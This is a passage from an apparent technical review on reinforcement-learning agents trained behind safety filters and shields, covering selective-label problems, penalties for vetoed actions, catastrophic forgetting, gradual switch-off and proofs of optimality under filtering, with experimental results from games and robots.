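| Misses 99% of the actions it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| 80% chance of a false stop in a good run | 47% | 92% |
| 99% chance of a false stop in a good run | 59% | 61% |

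The margins of error for RLIF reach 25 percentage points, so only the large differences in its column are meaningful. RIFT's advantage disappears in the last row, where false stops end almost every run early and the agent rarely observes what comes later.

Random misses do little damage to RIFT because they reduce all interventions by the same factor. If the filter misses a share p of bad actions at random, the average penalty for each falls from 1 to 1 − p, and the face with the fewest interventions stays the same. A systematic gap in the filter is worse. When the filter used only horizontal criteria, the RIFT agents that failed crashed into the ground, a danger the filter did not cover. With enough data, a filter that catches one bad action in a hundred at random can reveal more than a filter that catches every case of one hazard and none of another.

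All of these supervisors were programs that judged one action at a time. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. An agent that assumes such an intervention was a response to its latest action will draw the wrong conclusion, although RIFT's results with late stops suggest that a good prior partly corrects this error. The robot's failures in these tasks involved getting stuck, not catastrophes, and someone guarding a stairwell would presumably react to a single move.

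### Refused actions have no outcome

Every veto so far has been correct, apart from the deliberate false stops. Suppose the warehouse filter also vetoes crossing a dark mat by the entrance, because the mat looks like a hole on camera. The robot never crosses the mat, so nobody finds out that crossing it is harmless. If the filter mistakenly permits a move into a real hole, the robot's fall reveals the mistake. Ordinary experience therefore can't correct a filter that is too strict, but it can correct one that is too lenient, though only after a catastrophe.

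Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example, in *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail, where a court observes whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge grants release. Learning theorists call the same situation apple tasting. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, gave that name to a model where the learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on what it accepts, as a taster learns nothing about the taste of a rejected apple.

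A mistaken veto can also teach the robot the wrong rule. "Avoid drops" allows crossing a flat mat, so one veto at the mat eliminates this correct rule from the version space. "Avoid dark patches" remains because it fits the vetoes at both the mat and the stairwell. An agent that allowed for a few errors in the record might have kept the correct rule.

A common way to correct lopsided data is to give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often don't work for selective labels, even if no relevant information is missing from the data. For example, if a filter vetoes every action of some kind, there are no accepted cases of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose instead treating the experts' decision as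 if it were the outcome wherever the experts reliably agree. That is sensible at the stairwell, but at the mat it would entrench the error if all the overseers were looking at the same misleading camera image.

The problem gets worse when a blocker keeps retraining on data that its own decisions have selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who publishes a scoring rule, accepts everyone above a threshold and observes outcomes only for those people. The rule also influences the population it will judge next, much as an agent changes its proposals in response to a filter. Evaluation is also harder because, as D’Amour (2025) notes in the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. For example, a warehouse that wants to know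 how often its robot would fall if the filter were looser has only logs recorded under the strict filter.

A rule can still be learned in principle from one-sided feedback, but the learner may make more mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that the Littlestone dimension (L), a measure of how complicated a set of candidate rules is, determines whether the rules can be learned, as it does with full feedback. With full feedback and a correct rule among the candidates, a learner can keep its total mistakes to at most L, however many items it judges. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that with one-sided feedback, a learner that makes no random choices can limit its mistakes over T items to the order of √(L × T × log T), which grows with T, and that for some sets of rules it can do no better.

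These guarantees also depend on tasting, which means accepting some items the learner suspects are bad to find out whether they are. A filter that must never let a catastrophe through cannot do this, so its mistaken vetoes last until it gets information from another source.

### What narrows the set of rules

The argument is strongest when an agent receives only yes-or-no vetoes, in a single place, and knows nothing else. Each of these conditions can change.

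Vetoes can come with a numeric score. Suppose the filter allows the robot to roll down a 1-centimetre step and vetoes a 9-centimetre one. The limit could be anywhere in between. If the filter instead gives the steps safety scores of +4 and −4, and the score is known to fall linearly with depth, the limit is at 5 centimetres, where the score reaches zero. Bennett and colleagues compare the two kinds of label in general and find that numeric labels leave a far smaller region of disagreement, even when the numbers are somewhat noisy. Scores can also help to identify the feature that matters. If a kerb scores −1 and a two-storey drop scores −10, and both are marked with the same tape, the tape can't explain the difference. But the score must track harm, and a penalty based on the distance between the proposed action and its replacement may not. Bennett and colleagues work with binary labels because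 people can give a yes or no more easily than a number.

Prior knowledge can shrink the set of candidate rules. If the designers know that the filter responds to just one of the three features, only three of the 64 rules remain. But the designers have to be right. The safety guarantee of Bennett and colleagues' method holds only if the true rule is among the candidates, which they name as a major limitation. Suppose the robot's camera can't measure depth, so its designers consider only tape and location. Vetoes at a few other taped stairwells would eliminate "avoid this corner" and leave only "avoid yellow tape". The region of disagreement would then be empty, so the robot would roll off an unmarked loading dock without asking anyone.

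The agent can also look for varied settings itself. In SABRE, an algorithm that Bennett and colleagues propose, the agent takes only actions that are safe under every surviving rule, and it earns a temporary reward for reaching states where the rules conflict. Between runs, a person labels the disputed actions. The person can label "forward" at an edge as unsafe without anyone carrying it out. Seeking out these conflicts keeps the number of labels low. Under their bound, making the final policy ten times closer to optimal takes at least ten times as many episodes but adds only a roughly constant number of labels.

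SABRE was tested in a small artificial environment with four actions and runs of five steps. Over 7,000 episodes it reached a near-optimal return, took no unsafe actions, and asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. It received less reward than an ordinary agent for most of that time, because the path that revealed most about safety gave little reward.

A person's label is a judgment, not an outcome, so if that person also mistakes the dark mat for a hole, the error remains. SABRE also can't ask about states it hasn't observed, so in a building where tape and drops always occur together, its questions can't distinguish the two rules until somebody puts tape on flat ground or tells the robot the reason.

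## Experiments that switch the filter off after training

Researchers have tested trained agents without their filters in video games, grid worlds and a simulated robot task, with very different results. Some agents almost never attempt a catastrophe, while others do worse than agents trained with no protection. Much of the difference comes from whether the agent was penalized for proposing actions that the filter blocked, and whether it kept learning after the filter was removed.

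### Removing a mask

In the simplest version of the test, Huang and Ontañón trained their resource-harvesting agents with an action mask that hid most illegal moves, then evaluated them without the mask.

| Map size | Return with the mask | Return without it | Orders to an invalid unit, per game of at most 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
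| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Huang and Ontañón interpret this fairly favourably, because the agents still did something useful. On the largest map, usually only 2 of the 576 squares hold a unit that can take orders, so a random choice would be valid about once in 290 turns. The agents chose a valid unit on roughly a quarter of their turns. They had clearly learned which units were worth using, but they hadn't learned to avoid invalid choices, as expected when the mask removes the forbidden action from the gradient.

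Each forbidden action also lowers the return only a little here, because an order to an empty square just wastes a turn. On the smallest map, the agents kept 84% of their return while proposing 64 forbidden actions per game. The 84% would be irrelevant if each of those actions had been a move into a stairwell.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a much worse result. In Craftax, the return of their strongest masked agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when the true mask was removed. Even in a simple corridor task, where the agent mainly has to open doors, the return fell from 1.0 to 0.3. They conclude that the policy appeared to work only because the mask restricted its actions at every step.

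The collapse may be partly an artefact of the test, however. The paper describes the test as removing the mask, but the column of results is labelled as evaluation with *predicted* masks, and this agent had not been trained to predict them. If an untrained predictor's masks filtered the agent's actions, it may have lost useful actions as well as gaining forbidden ones. That would help explain why the performance of Huang and Ontañón's agents degraded much less sharply.

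Agents that learned to predict the mask did far better. They scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 when their own predictions replaced it. This is useful when the true mask exists only in a simulator, but these agents don't pass the switch-off test, because they still run behind a filter that is now part of their own network.

### Filters that penalise

A mask gives the agent no training signal against the actions it blocks, so an obvious remedy is to add a penalty. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the opponent so that it crashes.

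The shield acts at crossings, where it calculates, for each corridor the snake could enter, the lowest achievable probability of a collision over the next 15 steps. A strict shield blocks a corridor if that probability is above 1%, and a permissive one blocks it only above 50%. At every crossing, some of the shields also give the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked corridor, whether or not the agent tried to enter it. Losing the game also gives a reward of −100, so the penalty for a blocked corridor is as large as the one for a real crash.

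The researchers trained four agents for 270,000 steps each, with rewards that encouraged them to pursue the opponent. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield | Wins lost by switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
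| Permissive shield with penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the agents perform almost equally well and lose only when the opponent finishes its apples first. The last column therefore shows roughly how much each agent needed the shield. The penalty helped, but the safest agent was still the one that was allowed to crash throughout training.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes at the wrong step. An unshielded snake is penalized when it crashes, right after the move that caused the crash, whereas a shielded snake is penalized at a crossing for entering a corridor where it might crash several moves later. For example, the corridor might be empty, but the opponent could reach the far end first and trap the snake inside. The agent sees an empty corridor and receives a reward of −100, but it never sees the opponent trap it. It would have to learn from many such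 cases that the opponent's distance matters.

This explanation only partly fits the results. The permissive shield vetoes a corridor only when a crash has become likely, so its penalties should be easier to interpret than the strict shield's, but it produced the weaker agent. A gap of 35 wins in 1,000 could be luck, but in a second experiment, with a more cautious, apple-eating agent, a penalty from the strict shield also reduced crashes considerably and one from the permissive shield did not. A strict shield issues more vetoes, so perhaps the number of penalties matters more than how close each one is to the crash.

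Neither penalising shield let the agent practise recovering from a bad move. Once the shield is gone, a single mistake can take the snake into a position that it never met in training. The unshielded agent had been in such positions many times.

By contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), which also penalises intervened actions, proves safety guarantees for both training and deployment. The main drawback is that performance suffers if the filter would often interrupt the best policy. But such guarantees depend on how well the agent has solved the penalised problem, and a neural network that has played Snake for 270,000 steps may still be some way from solving it.

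Penalties did much better in a newer experiment. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a filter and a penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. Each agent had to steer a point robot across a flat area to a goal, with the start, goal and obstacles placed at random.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, which here is the robot's clearance, or its distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter limits how fast the robot can reduce that clearance. If the robot has 2 metres left and the limit is half the clearance per second, it can approach the obstacle at no more than 1 metre per second. When the agent proposes moving straight at the obstacle at 3 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 1 metre per second. It does not change any sideways movement.

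The penalty has two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal breaks the limit, which is 2 in this example. The second grows from 0 towards 1 as the proposal and its replacement move apart. A proposal that is slightly too fast therefore costs little, and one that is much too fast costs a lot. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
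| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the agent trained with only the filter was indistinguishable from the agent trained with both the filter and a penalty. With the filter off, the agent trained with both still reached the goal in more than nine runs out of ten, while the filter-only agent did so in fewer than four. The penalty accounts for nearly all of this difference, because an agent trained with only the penalty did about as well as the one trained with both. So the penalized agent behind the filter learned to avoid obstacles about as well as an agent that was free to hit them. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the agent trained with both did somewhat better than the penalty-only agent, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

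The agent in the bottom row, trained with neither filter nor penalty, had little reason to be careful, so its result doesn't show that real crashes teach little. A collision directly deducted just 1 point, while a single step straight towards the goal could earn 20. The designers multiplied the penalty for breaking the speed limit by 100, so an agent could lose far more points for an unsafe proposal than for an actual crash.

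Three differences could explain why the penalty worked so much better here than in Snake. The robot's task is simpler. Its penalty is also graded, whereas the strict Snake shield deducts 100 points for a corridor whether the risk of a crash is 2% or 99%. And the robot is penalized at the moment when it heads too fast toward a visible obstacle, so it can observe the relevant feature at that moment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

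The 92.7% success rate also means that the robot hit an obstacle or wall in 73 of 1,000 runs, compared with 10 with the filter on. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and ran the real robot without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when the operator's command would have taken it into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps. These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't provide a failure rate.

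### Learning to depend on the filter

The agent trained with only a filter did worse than the one trained with no safety measures (38.7% against 51.4%). Ignorance could explain part of this gap, since the unprotected agent had hit some obstacles in training. But the filtered agent may also have learned a bad habit from the filter.

Suppose the goal lies behind an obstacle and slightly to one side. The agent proposes to drive straight at the goal, and the filter removes the dangerous part of the movement. The robot slides along the obstacle and gets closer to the goal, so the agent receives a reward. Yang and colleagues used an on-policy algorithm, which attributes that reward to the action the agent proposed. Training therefore rewards the agent for proposing a collision course, just as it rewarded the warehouse robot for proposing "forward" at the stairwell.

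*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) warns that an agent may become dependent on its filter, and reports that penalising corrections can reduce the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that an agent trained on filtered actions may rely on the filter. It recommends giving the agent information about the corrections, such as how large they were or how close the agent came to the limit.

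An agent trained with a mask can't be rewarded for proposing a forbidden action, because it never gets to propose one. But it can still depend on the mask when choosing a route. In the aggressive version of Snake, all three agents trained behind a shield stopped concentrating on apples and tried to win by cutting off the opponent. This is a good plan while the shield prevents crashes, but it is risky without the shield.

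The warehouse robot might similarly learn to take the aisle right beside the stairwell, because the filter always stops it from falling. A robot that expected to fall now and then would take a wider aisle. Once the filter is off, the robot trained with it is more likely to fall, both because it proposes unsafe actions at the edge and because it spends more time there.

None of this is a problem if the filter stays on permanently, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) assumes. Removing the filter also removes its guarantee, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, because the guarantee covered only the filtered action.

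### Learning and then forgetting

An agent can also learn to avoid a catastrophe and later lose that knowledge. Saunders and colleagues found this in their Atari experiments, where each veto carried a large penalty.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the agent must never move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. They chose hazards that an agent can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. One researcher watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and vetoed catastrophic moves. A blocker trained on those vetoes then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

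The blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but in Road Runner the agent eventually found a way of dying that the blocker didn't detect and that earned extra points. Correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels made deaths about 20 times rarer but didn't eliminate them.

The Pong agent learned a lot from being blocked. At first, it attempted a catastrophe in about one observation in 166. After 200,000 frames, the rate had fallen to about one in 100,000. But it never reached zero, and the trained agent still attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in 100. The researchers counted these attempts while the blocker was still on, to estimate how many catastrophes would have happened without it.

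There were two likely culprits. The agent draws its actions at random from its probabilities, so even a good policy will occasionally draw a bad action. Or the agent, which was still training, might be losing what it had learned. To find out, Saunders and colleagues removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action. Separately, they stopped the training by setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero. These are the attempted catastrophes per episode:

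| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice made attempts more than six times as frequent, which suggests that it wasn't the main cause. Stopping the learning cut attempts by three quarters, and doing both eliminated them. Saunders and colleagues therefore blame catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it learns new things. ("Catastrophic" here refers to the loss of knowledge, not to harm.) After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

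This kind of forgetting happens because the agent is penalized only when it tries the catastrophic move. Once it keeps away from the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no penalties for going there. But it keeps adjusting the same network to play better Pong, and those adjustments also change the score of the catastrophic move. If the score rises, no penalty corrects it until the agent tries the move again. The agent then relearns to avoid the move, and the forgetting starts again.

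This could also explain why the agent without randomness did worst. An agent that samples its actions will sometimes try the bad move while its probability is still low, and the penalty then lowers that probability early. An agent that always takes its top-ranked action isn't penalised for the bad move until that move ranks first, and then it makes the move every time until the penalties take effect. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

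Experiencing real catastrophes didn't prevent forgetting either. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that started with the same human overseer and later received penalties for catastrophes but no vetoes. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best possible score for a whole game, so even a perfect game couldn't make up for one catastrophe. The agent learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but its catastrophe rate didn't appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

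This comparison is weaker evidence about the value of experiencing harm than it may seem. Moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen has no bad effect in ordinary Pong, so the unblocked agent learned about the harm only from a penalty that the designers chose, and the blocked agent received the same kind of penalty. The comparison shows that a network can forget a penalty with or without a filter, but not whether an agent would remember experiencing harm better than being blocked from it.

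Other experiments also found that agents that learn from accidents continue to have them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations by unshielded agents, and found that larger penalties made them safer but didn't guarantee safety. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an unshielded agent to cross slippery ground beside lava. It learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. The agent lost 1 point for falling in and gained 1 for reaching the goal, so it may have kept falling because a shorter route was worth an occasional fall, rather than because it forgot what it had learned.

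The simplest remedy for forgetting is to stop training before removing the filter. The frozen Pong agent attempted no catastrophes when it always took its most probable action. But the fluctuating probability of catastrophic actions suggests that timing matters, since freezing the network during a lapse would preserve the lapse.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy for agents that continue to learn, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. The curse is that agents learn to avoid a catastrophe, forget about it, and have to experience it again. The remedy adds a second model, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a catastrophe is imminent. The agent subtracts a multiple of this probability when it estimates the value of an action. If the fear model predicts a 40% chance of a catastrophe and the multiplier is 10, the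 action's estimated value falls by 4. The penalty applies as the agent approaches the danger, so it reminds the agent of the danger without another catastrophe.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose by pursuing this altered goal, and show that the method tolerates some mistakes by the fear model. In their experiments, the method solved small environments in which ordinary agents kept having catastrophes, and it improved results on several Atari games. But their fear model learns from catastrophes that have happened. A filter prevents these, so the model would have to learn from vetoes instead.

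The blocker of Saunders and colleagues is already close to such a model. It is a separate network, trained on vetoes, that the agent's later learning can't overwrite. A designer could use its output both to block actions and as a continuous warning to the agent. The warning would share the blocker's errors, including those that occur where the blocker has learned the wrong feature.

Another remedy is to keep old records of danger and continue to train on them. *FAITH* (2026) stores earlier unsafe and near-unsafe steps explicitly to reduce forgetting, but it uses them to train the filter and the model that estimates safety. The agent that performs the task gets no safety term in its reward, so this method reduces forgetting in the filter but not in the agent.

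### Switching off the filter while the agent is still learning

In the experiments described so far, researchers either removed the filter at the end of training or left it on and counted the agent's attempts at blocked actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) removed the filter much earlier and let the agent keep learning.

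The experiments used six grid-based tasks in which the agent has incomplete information. In one, a rover has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel, with only noisy readings of its position and fuel level. In another, the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, but can see only a short distance unless it spends a turn scanning the grid. The shield worked as an action mask, so the agent received no penalty for blocked actions.

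Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In two settings, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off suddenly or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. They counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule and averaged the counts over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
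|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

This appears to contradict the Snake experiment, in which agents trained behind a shield were less safe without it than agents that never had one. In this experiment, the agents trained behind a shield were safer, by a factor of about 200 when it was switched off gradually.

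The two experiments differ in whether the agents kept learning after the shield was removed. The Snake agents had finished learning by then, so the test measured what they had learned behind the shield. The agents of Carr and colleagues still had most of their training ahead, and their unsafe actions now went through and earned a negative reward. Their final count therefore reflects both what the agents had learned behind the shield and what they later learned from real violations.

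The results after the shield was suddenly switched off suggest that the agent had learned little about danger while shielded. All 1,867 violations must have happened in the 4,000 episodes after the switch-off, so the agent broke the rule in 47% of them. The agent that never had a shield broke the rule in 63% of its episodes. The previously shielded agent did better but was still far from safe, much as one would expect from the Snake results.

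The agent trained with the shield did have a head start on the task. In a maze full of traps, an agent moving at random without a shield lasts about 12 steps before it hits one. With the shield, it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. An agent that has already found the exit many times mainly has to learn what to avoid on the way. An agent that starts without the shield has to learn where the exit is and what to avoid at the same time, from episodes that mostly end in a trap. Snake gives a reward for every apple, so a head start may help less there.

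The gradual switch-off has a further advantage. Suppose that the warehouse robot proposes to roll over the edge on one visit in 20, and that the filter is on for 90% of visits. The robot then falls on

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

of its visits, or one in 200. Each fall teaches it to make the proposal less often. If its unsafe proposals become rarer faster than the filter fades, the number of falls per visit goes down even as the protection disappears. A sudden switch-off raises the rate to one in 20 immediately. It also cuts short many of the episodes in which the robot would otherwise have practised its task.

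The number of violations during learning, 27, depends partly on how quickly the shield fades out, because a shield that is still on most of the time prevents most violations. The five violations after learning are better evidence that the agent itself had become safer.

But all of these violations were real. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for shields that are too cautious, where breaking the rule is unfortunate but not disastrous. If the violations were catastrophes in the strict sense, even one of the 27 would be unacceptable. A designer could still fade out the filter inside a simulator, where the falls harm nobody, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulator matches the real stairwell.

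In one set of environments, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) reverses the order of a fade-out, which allows violations later in exchange for a better-informed agent. It starts with the shield off, applies it in every other episode after 20 episodes, and leaves it on after 30. The shield relies on a learned world model, which is likely to be poor at the start, so this schedule allows some early violations in order to give the shield a better model later.

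### Telling the causes of failure apart

An agent that fails the switch-off test may never have learned to avoid the action, may have learned and then forgotten, or may have learned to depend on the filter. These failures look the same in a final score, but designers can often distinguish them by recording the agent's unsafe proposals throughout training. A masked agent makes no such proposals, so designers can instead record the probability it would give the forbidden action without the mask.

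| Cause | Unsafe proposals over the course of training | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No steady fall | A penalty, or training the agent to predict vetoes |
| Learned, then forgot | Fall, then return in bursts | Stopping the learning, a fear model, or replaying old records |
| Learned to depend on the filter | Rise, or the agent spends more time near the hazard | Penalising corrections, or fading the filter out where violations are tolerable |

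The first row needs careful interpretation because a forbidden action can become less likely for reasons unrelated to danger. In Huang and Ontañón's game, the masked agents came to prefer useful units, which left less probability for the others. A tester could check for this by removing the useful actions or their rewards and seeing whether the agent then chooses the forbidden one.

The causes can also occur together, and fixing one may not fix another. Freezing the network would not have helped the robot that trained with only a filter, because it would have preserved the robot's habit of driving at obstacles. A penalty makes up for an agent's ignorance only while the agent remembers the penalty, as the Pong agent did in 99 episodes out of 100.

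## Proofs and robot experiments in which the filter stays on

If a reliable filter stays on permanently, engineers can rely on it for safety and train the agent only on the task. A 2025 theorem shows that this separation need not reduce performance, and in several 2026 experiments robots trained this way did better than robots that learned the task and the safety rules together.

### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

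*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares two problems. In the first, the agent must find the best policy among those that never cause a catastrophe. In the second, it may propose any action, but a filter corrects each proposal before it takes effect. The paper proves that an optimal policy for the second problem earns as much reward as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on.

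The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect. A state is safe if the agent can avoid catastrophe forever from there. A perfect filter always returns an action that is certain to lead to another safe state, and it never changes an action that already does so. A filter that keeps the agent off a harmless dark mat breaks the second condition, and the agent can then do no better than the best policy that this filter allows. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

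The warehouse robot illustrates the main step of the proof. Suppose that at the stairwell "left" leads to a return of 10, "right" to 6 and "back" to 2, and that the filter turns "forward" into "left". "Forward" is then also worth 10 in the filtered world, so the highest value among all four actions is the same as among the three safe ones. In general, a vetoed proposal can't raise the maximum because it always takes the value of some safe action, and the filter can't lower the maximum because every safe action remains available.

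The full proof applies this to every state. The best values satisfy an equation like the one for Q-learning, which uses the highest value available in each state. This equation is the same in both worlds and has only one solution because the discount rate is below 1, so the best values are the same. A policy gets the same return as its corrected actions. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered world is therefore within ε of the best safe policy's return.

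This proof doesn't require the agent to know about danger. A robot that always proposes "forward" at the stairwell earns 10, and so does one that always proposes "left". Both are optimal, but the first would fall if somebody switched the filter off.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find an optimal policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves a related equivalence, but also shows that an agent can fail to find the best action because of action aliasing, in which the filter changes different proposals into the same safe action. In a small quadrotor demonstration, the agent still proposed an action outside the safe range after 50 updates, and the filter didn't correct it to the best safe action. Errors in the agent's value estimates can reduce this problem by making equally rewarded proposals look different.

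*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested the approach on two simulated driving tasks. A car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. Over five training runs per task, the car never hit anything, and its final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. It also learned faster on the circle task, because the unfiltered agents kept driving into the wall.

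### Adding a filter afterwards, or training with it

A designer could instead train the agent without a filter and add one at the end. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a limit on how much return this can cost:

loss ≤ √2 × γ × ε × √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the filter can move the agent's action probabilities in any state, and ε is the largest advantage of any action. The bound is weak for long tasks. With γ at 0.99, ε at 1 and δ at only 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,400. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the whole return can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

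Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had already measured the drawback in 2024. They trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight, with limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits cut off the outer edge of the figure, so the agent couldn't follow the path exactly without breaking them. Some agents trained without a filter, with or without a penalty for breaking the limits. Others trained with a filter, started each run from a safe state, and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The maximum return was 250.

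| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with it off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent that did best with the filter on was almost useless without it. Anyone judging it by the switch-off test would reject it, even though it was the best choice for a drone whose filter stays on. It also flew more smoothly than the agent trained with no filter or penalty, which kept pushing against the limits, so the filter had to keep correcting it.

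The advantage over a simple violation penalty was only 4 points in simulation, though, where returns varied by about 14. On a real drone, the best filter-trained agent scored 316 out of 375, against 312 for an agent trained with a violation penalty and 264 for one trained with neither. The larger benefit came during training, when the unfiltered agents broke the limits in at least two thirds of steps and the filtered ones in about 0.2%.

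### Robots that learn to work with their filters

Later experiments used harder tasks, where training with the filter made a much bigger difference. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two four-legged robots play touchdown, a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end first, on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

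The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that did everything it could to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot to win with this filter in place. The robot received no penalty when the filter corrected it and no description of the filter. For comparison, they trained robots with four standard methods that combine safety and winning in one policy, and tested each with and without the same filter added afterwards. The robots played 31,200 simulated games with each method.

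| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at a violation | 56% | 51% | 84% | 88% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 53% | 54% | 76% | 89% |
| Cap on expected violations | 38% | 41% | 65% | 84% |
| Penalty that adjusts to meet a cap | 37% | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Trained inside the filter | not tested | 77% | not tested | 90% |

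Adding the filter afterwards made the other robots safer but hardly helped them win. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, it lowered the win rate of three of the four robots, in one case from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots kept proposing moves that the filter had to correct, which interrupted their play. The robot trained with the filter on had learned tactics that worked with the corrections, such as feints and sudden turns.

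The filter-trained robot also did best against a human opponent, succeeding in 7 of 10 rounds as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The next best robot succeeded in 5 and 6. Ten rounds per role are too few to establish such a small difference, but the human also ran faster against the filter-trained robot, so its rounds were probably harder.

*FAITH* extends the approach to a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which has to walk on command while keeping its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, the robot stayed out in 80% of 4,096 runs. The robot trained with a learned filter stayed out in 99.95%, or all but about two runs, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A simpler filter added to the finished walking policy could match that safety, but only with a return about 8% lower.

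Both the filter and the training differ in that comparison. A separate test on a simulated car isolated the effect of the training. With the filter on, a policy trained without the filter's corrections had a return of 9.0 and a safety rate of 98.4%, compared with 19.2 and 100% for a policy trained with them.

Training with the filter on may not be enough if the agent can't observe what the filter reacts to. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied humanoids that copy a reference motion, such as reaching forward, while a filter keeps them away from obstacles. The copying policy has no information about the obstacles. The hand should move right to avoid a ball slightly to the left of its path, and left to avoid one slightly to the right. But the policy's observations are the same in both cases until the filter steps in,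 so no penalty can teach it which way to go.

The researchers therefore gave the policy the filter's measurements of how close the most pressing obstacle is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes of action would lead away from it. They also gave the policy a record of recent corrections and penalized it for needing them. Compared with training with the filter alone, this cut the time spent breaking the safety limits by 91% for one pretrained policy and 21% for another. On a real humanoid robot, all ten reaching trials finished, whereas an operator had to stop five of the ten trials with the simpler training.

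This shows that an agent may need to know something about the danger even when the filter is permanent. Here it needed to know where the limits were, but not why they existed. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent observes the full state.

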